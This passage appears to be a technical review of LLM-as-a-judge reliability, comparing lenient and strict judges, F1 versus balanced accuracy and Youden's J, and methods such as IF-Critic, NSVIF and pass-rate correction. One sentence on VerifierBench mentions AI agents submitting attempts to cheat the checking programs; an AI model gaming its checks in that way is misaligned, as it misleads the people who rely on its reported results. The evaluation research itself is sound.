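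### Judges that reject too much

A strict judge can have the same negative F1 as a lenient one. On TRACE, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B scored 0.597 and 0.595 when they judged one constraint at a time. The counts recovered from their F1 scores show how different they were:

| | GPT-4.1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Real passes accepted | 95% | 88% |
| Real failures caught | 52% | 64% |
| False acceptances | 142 | 106 |
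| False rejections | 67 | 154 |
| Precision on failures | 70% | 55% |
| Negative F1 | 0.597 | 0.595 |

QwQ-32B caught about 36 more failures than GPT-4.1 but wrongly rejected about 87 more passes. Which model scores higher on failures depends on the share of passes in the test set. QwQ-32B would lead by 0.73 to 0.66 if half the items were passes, but GPT-4.1 would lead by 0.42 to 0.34 if 95% were passes.

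A strict judge can score lower on failures than on passes even when it misses almost no failures. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grading of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human ratings. The grader accepted 85% of the correct answers and rejected 97% of the incorrect ones. False rejections made up 92% of its errors, because it often rejected accurate answers that lacked detail. Its positive F1 works out at 0.91 and its negative F1 at 0.82. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the grader was too lenient.

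A small audit in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) suggests that a strong model can also be too strict about instructions. GPT-5-Pro checked whether 200 model outputs followed the format and other explicit requirements in their prompts, and rejected 37. The researchers reviewed ten of the rejected outputs and ten of the accepted ones and found that all 20 complied, so all ten of the rejections they reviewed were wrong.

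All ten rejections in the sample were wrong. If the researchers chose them at random, probably no more than about eight of the 37 rejections were correct. But the prompt told GPT-5-Pro to reject an output when uncertain, so its strictness may come more from the instructions than from the model. The sample also contained no real failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many GPT-5-Pro would catch.

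Prompts can encourage fault-finding in other ways. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge a correct program and a faulty one for each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked them to explain the faults and fix the code. Some models both rejected many correct programs and accepted many faulty ones. Both this study and the one by Jain and colleagues tested GPT-4o on short Python programs, but in the latter the typical error was wrongly accepting. Jin and Chen asked about the code itself, while Jain and colleagues asked about a teaching assistant's feedback on it.

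### Can the judge do the task itself?

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions as problems became harder. The share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend, although a judge that cannot solve a problem might be expected to accept wrong solutions.

The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. If their own answer was wrong, they rejected a correct solution for disagreeing with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. Being unable to do the task therefore seems to make judges too strict more than too lenient, at least where there is one correct answer to compare. Most constraints on style or content have no single correct answer.

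Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges overall, measured by the mean of TPR and TNR. The link was strongest for problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, even the more capable judges levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Strict judges also reject many correct answers to questions they can answer themselves. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied judges of trivia answers with an adjustable cut-off for acceptance. To bring acceptance down to 35%, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma judges had to require a probability of at least 0.97 to 0.998 that the answer was right. They were more likely to wrongly reject answers to questions they could not answer themselves, but two thirds to four fifths of the wrong rejections were on questions that the judge answered correctly when asked directly. Much of the strictness therefore came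 from the cut-off rather than missing knowledge.

Some apparent strictness may also come from the gold labels. Andrade and colleagues used scripts as the reference, and these sometimes passed an agent that bought the first product it found when the task was to buy the cheapest. If a judge rejected this attempt for not comparing prices, that counted as a false rejection, though many people would agree with it.

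### Which cause applies to which judge?

The published rates make it possible to separate the causes for individual judges. In the table below, the column for an even split shows what negative F1 would be with equal numbers of passes and failures. The last column shows how many of the judge's errors were false acceptances:

| Judge and test | TPR | TNR | Negative F1 | Even split | False acceptances among errors |
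|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, EvalCritic | 99% | 17% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, EvalCritic | 98% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1, TRACE | 95% | 52% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 68% |
| Judge at 96% and 25%, programming feedback | 96% | 25% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, EvalCritic | 92% | 71% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 59% |
| QwQ-32B, TRACE | 88% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 84% | 54% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 19% |
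| Grader of legal answers | 85% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 8% |

The EvalCritic rows use the whole checklist in one prompt, and the TRACE rows use one constraint at a time.

Leniency is the main cause of the low scores for Qwen-2.5-72B and for GPT-4.1 on EvalCritic. Nearly all their errors are false acceptances, and an even split of passes and failures would hardly change their scores. The same is true of Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4-32B. Most of the 14 judges of programming feedback were also lenient. The shortage of failures lowered their scores further, but with a TNR of 25%, their negative F1 could not exceed 0.40 at any base rate.

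Judges that reason at length before answering, such as QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-3-Pro, score low for mixed reasons. They catch more failures but also reject more sound responses, and these false rejections lower the score more when most responses are sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score on programming feedback comes mostly from false rejections on a test where failures are rare. QwQ-32B was much stricter still on the medical reasoning in *MedPRMBench*.

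There is less evidence on the newest models, and it suggests they are strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96%) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70%). On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted no attempts to cheat but only 23% of the valid solutions. A program can reject a valid solution that takes an approach the model did not foresee when writing the program. A model that reads the solution directly can allow for that approach, so the same models may be less strict, or even lenient, when they give verdicts themselves.

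## What raises a judge's score on failures, and at what cost?

Most ways of improving a lenient judge make it reject more responses. Some of the additional rejections are correct and some are not, and the two F1 scores need different proportions of correct ones in order to rise. Negative F1 is 2TN divided by the number of real failures plus the number of rejections. An additional rejection always adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if it is correct. If *s* is the share of additional rejections that are correct, then

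negative F1 rises if *s* > negative F1 / 2

positive F1 rises if *s* > 1 − positive F1 / 2

If a judge with a positive F1 of 0.90 and a negative F1 of 0.40 starts rejecting more cases, its negative F1 rises if more than 20% of the additional rejections are correct, but its positive F1 rises only if more than 55% are. Even random rejections can raise the negative F1 of a very lenient judge. On EvalCritic, Qwen-2.5-72B had a negative F1 of 0.278, so only about 14% of its additional rejections needed to be correct. About a quarter of the cases it accepted were failures, so it could have raised its score by rejecting some of those accepted cases at random. A higher negative F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of false rejections that came with it.

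### Training a judge on filtered verdicts

IF-Critic, the judge with the highest overall average in its own evaluation, started as Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small general-purpose model. Wen and colleagues collected 55,000 instructions from real use and had two models from a pool of 15 respond to each. They used DeepSeek-R1 to split the instructions into checklists, then trained a separate checklist generator on them. In a manual check of 1,000 samples, 97.5% of the generated checklists were entirely correct.

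DeepSeek-R1 then wrote five critiques of each response, with an explanation and a verdict for every constraint. Wen and colleagues filtered the critiques in four steps:

1. Two other models checked whether each explanation was correct and whether it matched the verdict. One objection was enough to discard a critique, and this removed 11.3% of the data.
2. DeepSeek-R1 revised its critiques of length limits to match a program's measurements.
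3. A majority vote among the critiques decided the final verdict. If fewer than 75% of them agreed, the constraint was dropped.
4. Among the explanations that supported the final verdict, the one most similar in wording to the others was kept.

The model calls for all this cost about $4,000. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the filtered critiques for 60% of the data. In the second, it wrote ten critiques of each remaining response. Wen and colleagues looked for critiques with at least one wrong verdict and made corrected copies, changing only the wrong verdicts and their explanations. They took the new explanations from the model's other attempts. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text over another, to teach the model to prefer the corrected copies. Because the rest of each critique was unchanged, the training concentrated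 on the verdicts that had been wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions with parts of this process missing or changed. The scores are average F1:

| Version | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.840 | 0.895 |
| No filtering | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.780 |
| No check by other models | 0.851 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.874 |
| No length check | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
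| No majority vote | 0.840 | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.849 |
| No preference training | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| Preference training on whole critiques | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| Trained on one constraint at a time | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.859 |

The check by other models contributed the least. One of the two checkers was Qwen-2.5-72B, which caught only 17% of the failures on EvalCritic when it served as a judge, so it may have flagged few problems. Preference training helped only in the version that isolated the wrong verdicts. When the pairs were whole critiques that differed in many places, the judge did worse than without preference training on three of the four sets and no better on the fourth.

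IF-Critic, the finished judge, made fewer errors of both kinds than its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. On EvalCritic, IF-Critic made about 95 false acceptances and 54 false rejections, while DeepSeek-R1 made about 133 and 83 when it judged the whole checklist. A larger base model would not have helped much, since a 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.858 over the four sets, compared with 0.865 for the 14-billion version and 0.810 for the 7-billion version.

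A related method has a clearer cost. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, retrained a judge of maths reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Such judges usually learn by labelling one step at a time as correct or faulty. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73% of the steps are correct, which Agrawal and colleagues identify as one source of leniency. They instead gave the judge a correct and a faulty continuation of the same partial solution and trained it to score the correct one higher:

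loss = −log σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋)

Here *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the scores for the correct and the faulty continuation, and the function σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the gap between the scores widens. They obtained more faulty continuations without new labels by taking steps from later in the same solution. Such a step may be true, but it doesn't yet follow from what has been written.

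On *PRMBench*, the retrained judge caught 53% of faulty steps, up from 31%, but accepted 87% of sound steps, down from 95%. The benchmark has more than five sound steps for every faulty one, so for each additional faulty step it caught, the judge also rejected about two more sound ones. The benchmark's score, which is close to average F1, still rose from 65.5 to 68.0. The retrained judge also balanced the two errors better across a range of cut-offs, which shows that it did not just become stricter. Agrawal and colleagues name the increase in false rejections as the main limitation. They consider it acceptable when a judge picks the best of many solutions, since sampling another solution can replace one that was wrongly rejected.

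### One constraint at a time or the whole checklist

Developers can also change the prompt. In the IF-Critic evaluation, Wen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, usually did better when given the whole checklist at once, while the other models did better with one constraint at a time.

The error rates show why. Each cell in the two middle columns gives the share of real passes accepted on EvalCritic and then the share of real failures rejected, both recovered from the published F1 scores. The last column is the average F1 over all four test sets, first for one constraint at a time and then for the whole checklist:

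| Judge | One at a time | Whole checklist | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86% / 79% | 92% / 71% | 0.857 → 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 89% / 71% | 94% / 69% | 0.832 → 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% / 72% | 92% / 67% | 0.796 → 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | 83% / 72% | 95% / 56% | 0.792 → 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% / 49% | 98% / 41% | 0.794 → 0.771 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% / 34% | 99% / 25% | 0.736 → 0.712 |
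| GLM-4-32B | 98% / 31% | 98% / 22% | 0.694 → 0.677 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98% / 23% | 99% / 17% | 0.668 → 0.641 |

Every judge caught fewer failures with the whole checklist. The reasoning models gained from it only because they made fewer false rejections. On EvalCritic, QwQ-32B made about 116 fewer false rejections but about 65 more false acceptances. GPT-4.1 rarely rejected a sound response in either format, so it had little to gain. It made about 25 fewer false rejections but 31 more false acceptances.

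Wen and colleagues suggest that judging several constraints together is harder, but that long reasoning helps a model use the checklist to see how the constraints relate. This could reduce false rejections. For example, a judge that considers only a request for detail might reject a short answer that it would accept if it also considered the word limit.

The choice of format depends on which error matters more. Asking QwQ-32B about one constraint at a time is better for catching failures, even though it lowers the model's average F1. Using the whole checklist takes one call per response instead of one per constraint. Neither format solves the problem for the most lenient judges, and Qwen-2.5-72B misses more than three quarters of the failures in both.

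### Reasoning and repeated verdicts

The comparison between reasoning models and others mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the models. Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *IF-RewardBench* by comparing GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-32B with reasoning on and off. They also had each model judge the same responses several times and took a majority vote on every constraint.

They measured the effect on ranking, not on F1. Kendall's correlation compares the order in which a judge ranks several responses with the order that follows from the human labels. A value of 1 means that the two orders agree on every pair, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

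| Set-up | GLM-4.6 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Reasoning on | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| Majority of 3 verdicts | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| Majority of 5 verdicts | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| Majority of 9 verdicts | 0.480 | 0.294 |

Reasoning made a large difference for GLM-4.6 and a small one for Qwen-3-32B. Five verdicts cost five times as much as one, and more than five brought no clear gain. People scored 0.755 on the same task, and neither technique came close to raising the judges to that level.

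A better ranking does not guarantee a higher negative F1. The judge ranks responses by how many constraints each one passes. If it wrongly rejects the same constraint in every response to an instruction, all their scores fall equally and the order stays the same, but its negative F1 drops. The ranking also does not show whether the judge caught more failures or made fewer false rejections. Voting can remove random errors, but it cannot correct a mistake the judge makes nearly every time. That may be why repeated votes barely raised the share of failures caught in Andrade and colleagues' tests of web agents.

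*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 653 individual constraints that people had labelled as met, partly met or not met. Reasoning made the verdicts more accurate, but not always more stable when the same judge answered again or when the wording of the prompt or response changed slightly. Judges that did well overall were not always as reliable at detecting the two rarer labels, partly met and not met. Since 85% of the constraints were met, a judge could become more accurate just by making fewer false rejections.

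### Showing the judge only the relevant text

A long response gives a judge more places to overlook a problem. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge does better when it sees only the part of the response that a constraint governs. In its benchmark, models write documents from an outline with separate constraints for each section. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must trace the event back to its first official tournament.

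People labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, 227 of them passes and 78 failures. In the usual set-up, the judge saw the full request, with all its constraints, and the complete document, and had to decide about one constraint. In the narrower set-up, it saw a short request for a single section, the constraint, and only the text to which the constraint applied. It gave a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. The rates and separate F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts:

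| Judge and text shown | Passes accepted | Failures caught | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, whole document | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.863 | 0.220 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B, relevant text | 97.4% | 42.3% | 0.897 | 0.564 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole document | 90.3% | 5.1% | 0.810 | 0.077 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, relevant text | 57.7% | 62.8% | 0.677 | 0.439 | 0.558 |

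The average F1 rose by 0.19 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, but these gains mean very different things. Nearly all of Gemma's gain came from catching more failures. It caught 33 instead of 10 and made only three more false rejections.

When given the relevant text instead of the whole document, Qwen caught 49 failures rather than 4, but its false rejections rose from 22 to 96. Only 38% of its additional rejections were correct. That was more than enough to raise its very low negative F1, but its positive F1 fell and its accuracy dropped from 69% to 59%. Its judgement improved somewhat, from slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.06) to slightly better (0.16), but most of the change was a shift from accepting nearly everything to rejecting almost half the cases.

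Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges mostly fail to find the relevant passage in a long document, and are less bad at assessing it once they have it. The experiment supports this only in part, because the narrower set-up both shortened the text and removed the other constraints from the request, and either change could have helped. With the shorter request, widening the text from a single table or list to the whole section around it changed the average F1 by at most 0.01.

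Two features of the labelled set may also affect the results. The annotators saw only the text given to the judge in the narrower set-up. If a document covered a required point in the wrong section, they would mark a failure where a judge reading the whole document could easily mark a pass. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the pairs partly by the verdicts of their original judge, Qwen2.5-32B with the relevant text. That judge rejected 145 of the 305 pairs. If it usually rejects a smaller share, the sample contains too many of its rejections and makes it look stricter than it is.

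The method needs a record of which text each constraint applies to. *LIFT* has one because a program generates its tasks section by section. For an ordinary request, another model would first have to find the right passage, and it could pick the wrong one.

### Leaving the counting to code

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that uses code during the judging itself, whereas IF-Critic's length check used code only to prepare training data. In NSVIF, a language model first lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula combining them, for example with "and", "or" or "if". For constraints that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword, it then writes a short Python program. For those that depend on meaning, such as a positive tone, it writes a prompt for a model to answer.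 Finally, a logic solver combines the results into one verdict on the whole response.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 responses to English writing tasks, 391 that met every constraint and 429 that did not. Their positive class is a response that satisfies the instruction, so their precision, recall and F1 all refer to passes. The other rates can be calculated from their error counts. All the methods in this table use GPT-4.1:

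| Method | Passes accepted | Failures caught | Positive F1 | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with two examples | 99.5% | 19.1% | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 55.8% | 90.4% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Discussion among three assigned roles | 84.7% | 72.7% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| NSVIF without code checks | 87.5% | 81.1% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| NSVIF | 95.4% | 94.6% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

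The optimised prompt told the model to list the constraints and check them step by step. It cut false acceptances from 347 to 41 but raised false rejections from 2 to 173. About 64% of the additional rejections were correct, just short of the 65.5% needed to raise positive F1. The optimised prompt therefore scores slightly lower than the simple one on positive F1, the paper's main measure, although it catches more than four times as many failures.

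Adding code checks reduced false acceptances from 81 to 23 and false rejections from 49 to 18. The version without them also splits the instruction into constraints and uses the solver, but a model checks every constraint. Few of the other methods reduce both errors at once. Code can do so because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate word counts, and an estimate can be too high or too low.

NSVIF's remaining errors come mostly from the language model inside it. In all 23 false acceptances, GPT-4.1 changed the response while passing it to the checking program, and the altered text met the constraints. Twelve of the 18 false rejections were wrong verdicts on tone or topic. In another four, the model could not produce a working program and the system fell back on asking a model directly.

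The test suits this approach well because a program can check eight of its ten types of constraint. The other two are tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because they are among the least subjective. Code could check less in requests that depend more on style or social context, so the gain would probably be smaller.

The benefit also depends on the model that writes the programs. These rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, first for the simple prompt and then for NSVIF:

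| Model | Passes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72% → 90% | 73% → 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% → 92% | 42% → 99% |
| GPT-4o | 93% → 74% | 19% → 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% → 25% | 16% → 93% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 got better at recognising both passes and failures, and Qwen3-Max caught far more failures without getting worse at recognising passes. GPT-4o sometimes misread the instruction and then wrote a program that checked the wrong thing. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint into the wrong group in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it would test whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

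As a result, GPT-4o-mini rejected three quarters of the sound responses. Its positive F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.37, but its negative F1 rose from about 0.27 to 0.71, so its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54. NSVIF mainly changed GPT-4o-mini from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything, which would look like an improvement if judged by the average alone.

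## When does the average rank judges wrongly, and what should replace it?

Whether a score ranks judges well depends on what the judges are used for. One of the most common uses is measuring what share of a model's responses pass, so that developers can compare models. Average F1 is sometimes higher for the judge that is worse at this, and researchers have proposed several other scores for choosing a judge.

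### How a judge's errors distort a pass rate

Suppose a model's true pass rate is *x*. The judge accepts most of the real passes and some of the failures, so the measured pass rate is

measured rate = TPR × *x* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *x*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. If two models have true pass rates of 80% and 60%, their measured rates are

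0.9 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.78

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.66

The better model's rate is too low and the weaker model's is too high, so a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. The shrinkage factor is always

*J* = TPR + TNR − 1

which is 0.6 for this judge. W. J. Youden proposed *J* in 1950 as a measure of diagnostic tests, and it is usually called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If *J* is negative, the judge tends to put the models in the wrong order.

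*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) illustrates *J* with a student who copies some of the answers to a yes/no exam and guesses the rest. The student's *J* equals the share of answers copied, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes". The error rates recovered from the IF-Critic evaluation give Qwen-2.5-72B a *J* of about 0.15 on EvalCritic, so it performs like a judge that knows 15% of the answers and guesses the rest, nearly always guessing "pass". A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 1.5 points with Qwen as the judge and as 7 points with IF-Critic, whose *J* is 0.71.

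The measured pass rate is too high when the true pass rate is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), and too low when it is above. This threshold is 75% for the judge in Lee and colleagues' example and about 98% for Qwen, so Qwen would overstate the pass rate of almost any model.

### Correcting a measured rate

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the distortion. Solving the first equation for *x* gives

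corrected rate = (measured rate + TNR − 1) / *J*

For the first model in the example, the formula gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice, TPR and TNR are estimates from a limited number of human labels, and this makes the corrected rate less certain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance. Here *m* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of responses judged, *x* is the corrected rate, and *P* and *F* are the numbers of human-labelled passes and failures:

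variance = [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*F* + *x*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*P*] / *J*²

Suppose the judge has checked 1,000 responses from the first model, and people have labelled another 200, of which 160 are passes and 40 are failures. The standard error is then 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 80% ± 8.9 points. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval slightly for small samples. Having the judge check more responses would narrow the interval only a little, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±7.8 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels, and dividing by *J*² magnifies it.

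Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 10,000 runs for each of 21 true pass rates. At all but a few of these rates, ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The method also reduced the errors in six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, but its intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

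### When human labels alone are better

One could also estimate the pass rate in the example from the 200 human labels alone. The margin would then be ±5.5 points, compared with ±8.9 for the corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for its corrected pass rate to be more precise than a rate estimated from the same number of human labels. A judge that is equally good at recognising passes and failures must be right about at least 85.4% of each. At that minimum, it has an advantage only for models with a true pass rate near 50%. A judge that is right about 90% of each has an advantage for pass rates from 17% to 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of which response people prefer.

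A different correction makes better use of the labels. Prediction-powered inference looks at how far the judge's pass rate differs from the human pass rate on the labelled responses, and adds that difference to the measured rate. A tuned version starts from the human pass rate and gives the judge's verdicts only as much weight as their quality justifies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction by TPR and TNR. Their formulas give these margins for the example:

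| Method | 95% margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| Correction by TPR and TNR | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points |

An advantage of the correction by TPR and TNR is that the labelled responses can come from a different model than the one being measured. Suppose a developer labels responses from the model with the 80% pass rate and then wants to measure the model with the 60% pass rate. On the labelled responses, the human pass rate is 2 points higher than the judge's. Prediction-powered inference would therefore raise the second model's measured rate from 66% to 68%, further from the true rate. The correction by TPR and TNR would return 60%.

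This works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when it does not. Two judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic test with known answers. In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

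| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the mistake worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Correcting with separate error rates removed that false certainty, but the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. Only the tuned method put the models in the right order, but it exaggerated the difference.

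Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing labels between them, but this check can also miss a problem. In maths, the two models were practically tied, and the estimated values of *J* did not clearly differ. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval again excluded zero.

### The case for balanced accuracy

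*J* seems the natural score for choosing a judge to compare models. Collot and colleagues argue for this, but recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it ranks judges exactly as *J* does, on a more familiar scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Average F1 treats both classes alike and stays the same if passes and failures swap names, but it depends on the base rate. For two of the medical judges in *MedPRMBench*, the lenient Meditron3-8B and the strict QwQ-32B, average F1 is 0.468 and 0.390. These scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know the base rate. The judges' balanced accuracies, which don't depend on it, are 0.53 and 0.51, so both were barely better than guessing.

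Collot and colleagues' main example compares their two safety judges on 917 safe responses and 83 violations. With a safe response counted as a pass, the results are:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses accepted | 784 (85.5%) | 848 (92.5%) |
| Violations rejected | 63 (75.9%) | 47 (56.6%) |
| Positive F1 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Negative F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Average F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 |
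| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on average F1 but lower on balanced accuracy. B missed 36 violations while A missed 20, yet B has the higher negative F1 because A's 133 false alarms lower its precision on violations.

How average F1 ranks the two judges depends on the mix of safe responses and violations. If half the responses were violations and both judges kept the same error rates, A would lead by 0.81 to 0.74. A loses its lead when about 84.5% of the responses are safe. The base rates in the IF-Critic evaluation, from 71% to 82%, are all below that point, but test sets will exceed it more often as models improve.

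The example has only 83 violations, so both balanced accuracies are quite uncertain. They differ by about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two judges' results as independent samples. The true uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller, because both judges saw the same responses, but the data do not firmly establish that A is better even by balanced accuracy.

### Does a higher *J* make differences easier to detect?

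A judge with a higher *J* shrinks a true difference less, but detecting the difference also depends on random variation. Suppose developers use judges A and B to compare two models whose violation rates are close to 8.3% and differ by 5 points, with 1,000 responses from each model. On average, judge A would show a difference of 3.1 points and judge B would show 2.5. But A flags more responses, so its measured rates vary more from sample to sample. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points for A and 1.4 for B. The expected difference is therefore about 1.7 standard errors for both judges, so they are equally good at detecting it.

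In Collot and colleagues' other example, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while judge B catches 40 and raises none. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because its *J* is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. A also has the higher average F1, 0.64 against 0.62. But to tell apart two models with violation rates near 20% as reliably as B does, A would need about a third more responses, because its false alarms add random variation.

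*J* therefore indicates how much of a true difference remains in the measured rates, but not how many responses are needed to detect that difference. That number matters less when the judge can check very many responses cheaply, and *J* is then a good guide.

### Testing the simulation

Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The models had violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Each score then picked a judge from its results on a separate labelled set:

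| Score used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Average F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 on violations | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The simulated judges are unlike real ones. The simulation chose each judge's detection rate and false alarm rate uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance, and in one scenario out of eight all three were. Developers usually choose among judges that are all better than chance and have similar weaknesses, such as accepting nearly all passes and missing many failures. Balanced accuracy's lead of 4.5 percentage points could be larger or smaller for such judges.

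For these results, the paper's main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while its appendix gives 2,000 of each. With more responses, random variation matters less and several judges may tie by ordering all ten pairs correctly. The share of scenarios in which a score picks "the best judge" then depends on how the simulation breaks ties, so the average loss is more informative.

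Further runs give some support to the conclusion. When Collot and colleagues varied the share of violations in the labelled set from about half to under 5%, balanced accuracy always had the smallest average loss. It also did best across a wide range of sample sizes. The simulation is good evidence that balanced accuracy is a safer choice when the candidates could be almost any kind of judge, but weaker evidence that it is safer for a shortlist of strong judges.

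### When precision matters

Balanced accuracy does not directly measure precision on failures, so when failures are rare it can be high even if most of the cases a judge flags are passes. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier finds 100 of 101 rare cases in a set of about 100,000 and wrongly flags 5,000 others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but only 2% of its flags are correct, so a person reviewing them all would look at 51 cases for each real one. The average F1 is 0.51, which is low enough to suggest a problem.

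When the test set has the same mix of passes and failures as real use, dependence on the base rate can be an advantage. In Collot and colleagues' main example, judge A rejects 196 cases and judge B rejects 116, so reviewers would have 80 more cases to check with A. They would find 16 more violations, one for every five extra reviews. A company that expects a missed violation to be very costly would choose A, while one with few reviewers and mostly harmless violations might choose B.

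Every score sets an implicit price for such trades. Judge A raises four additional false alarms for every additional violation it catches:

| Score | False alarms that one more caught violation is worth | Preferred judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | B |
| Average F1 | About 2.8 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 11 | A |

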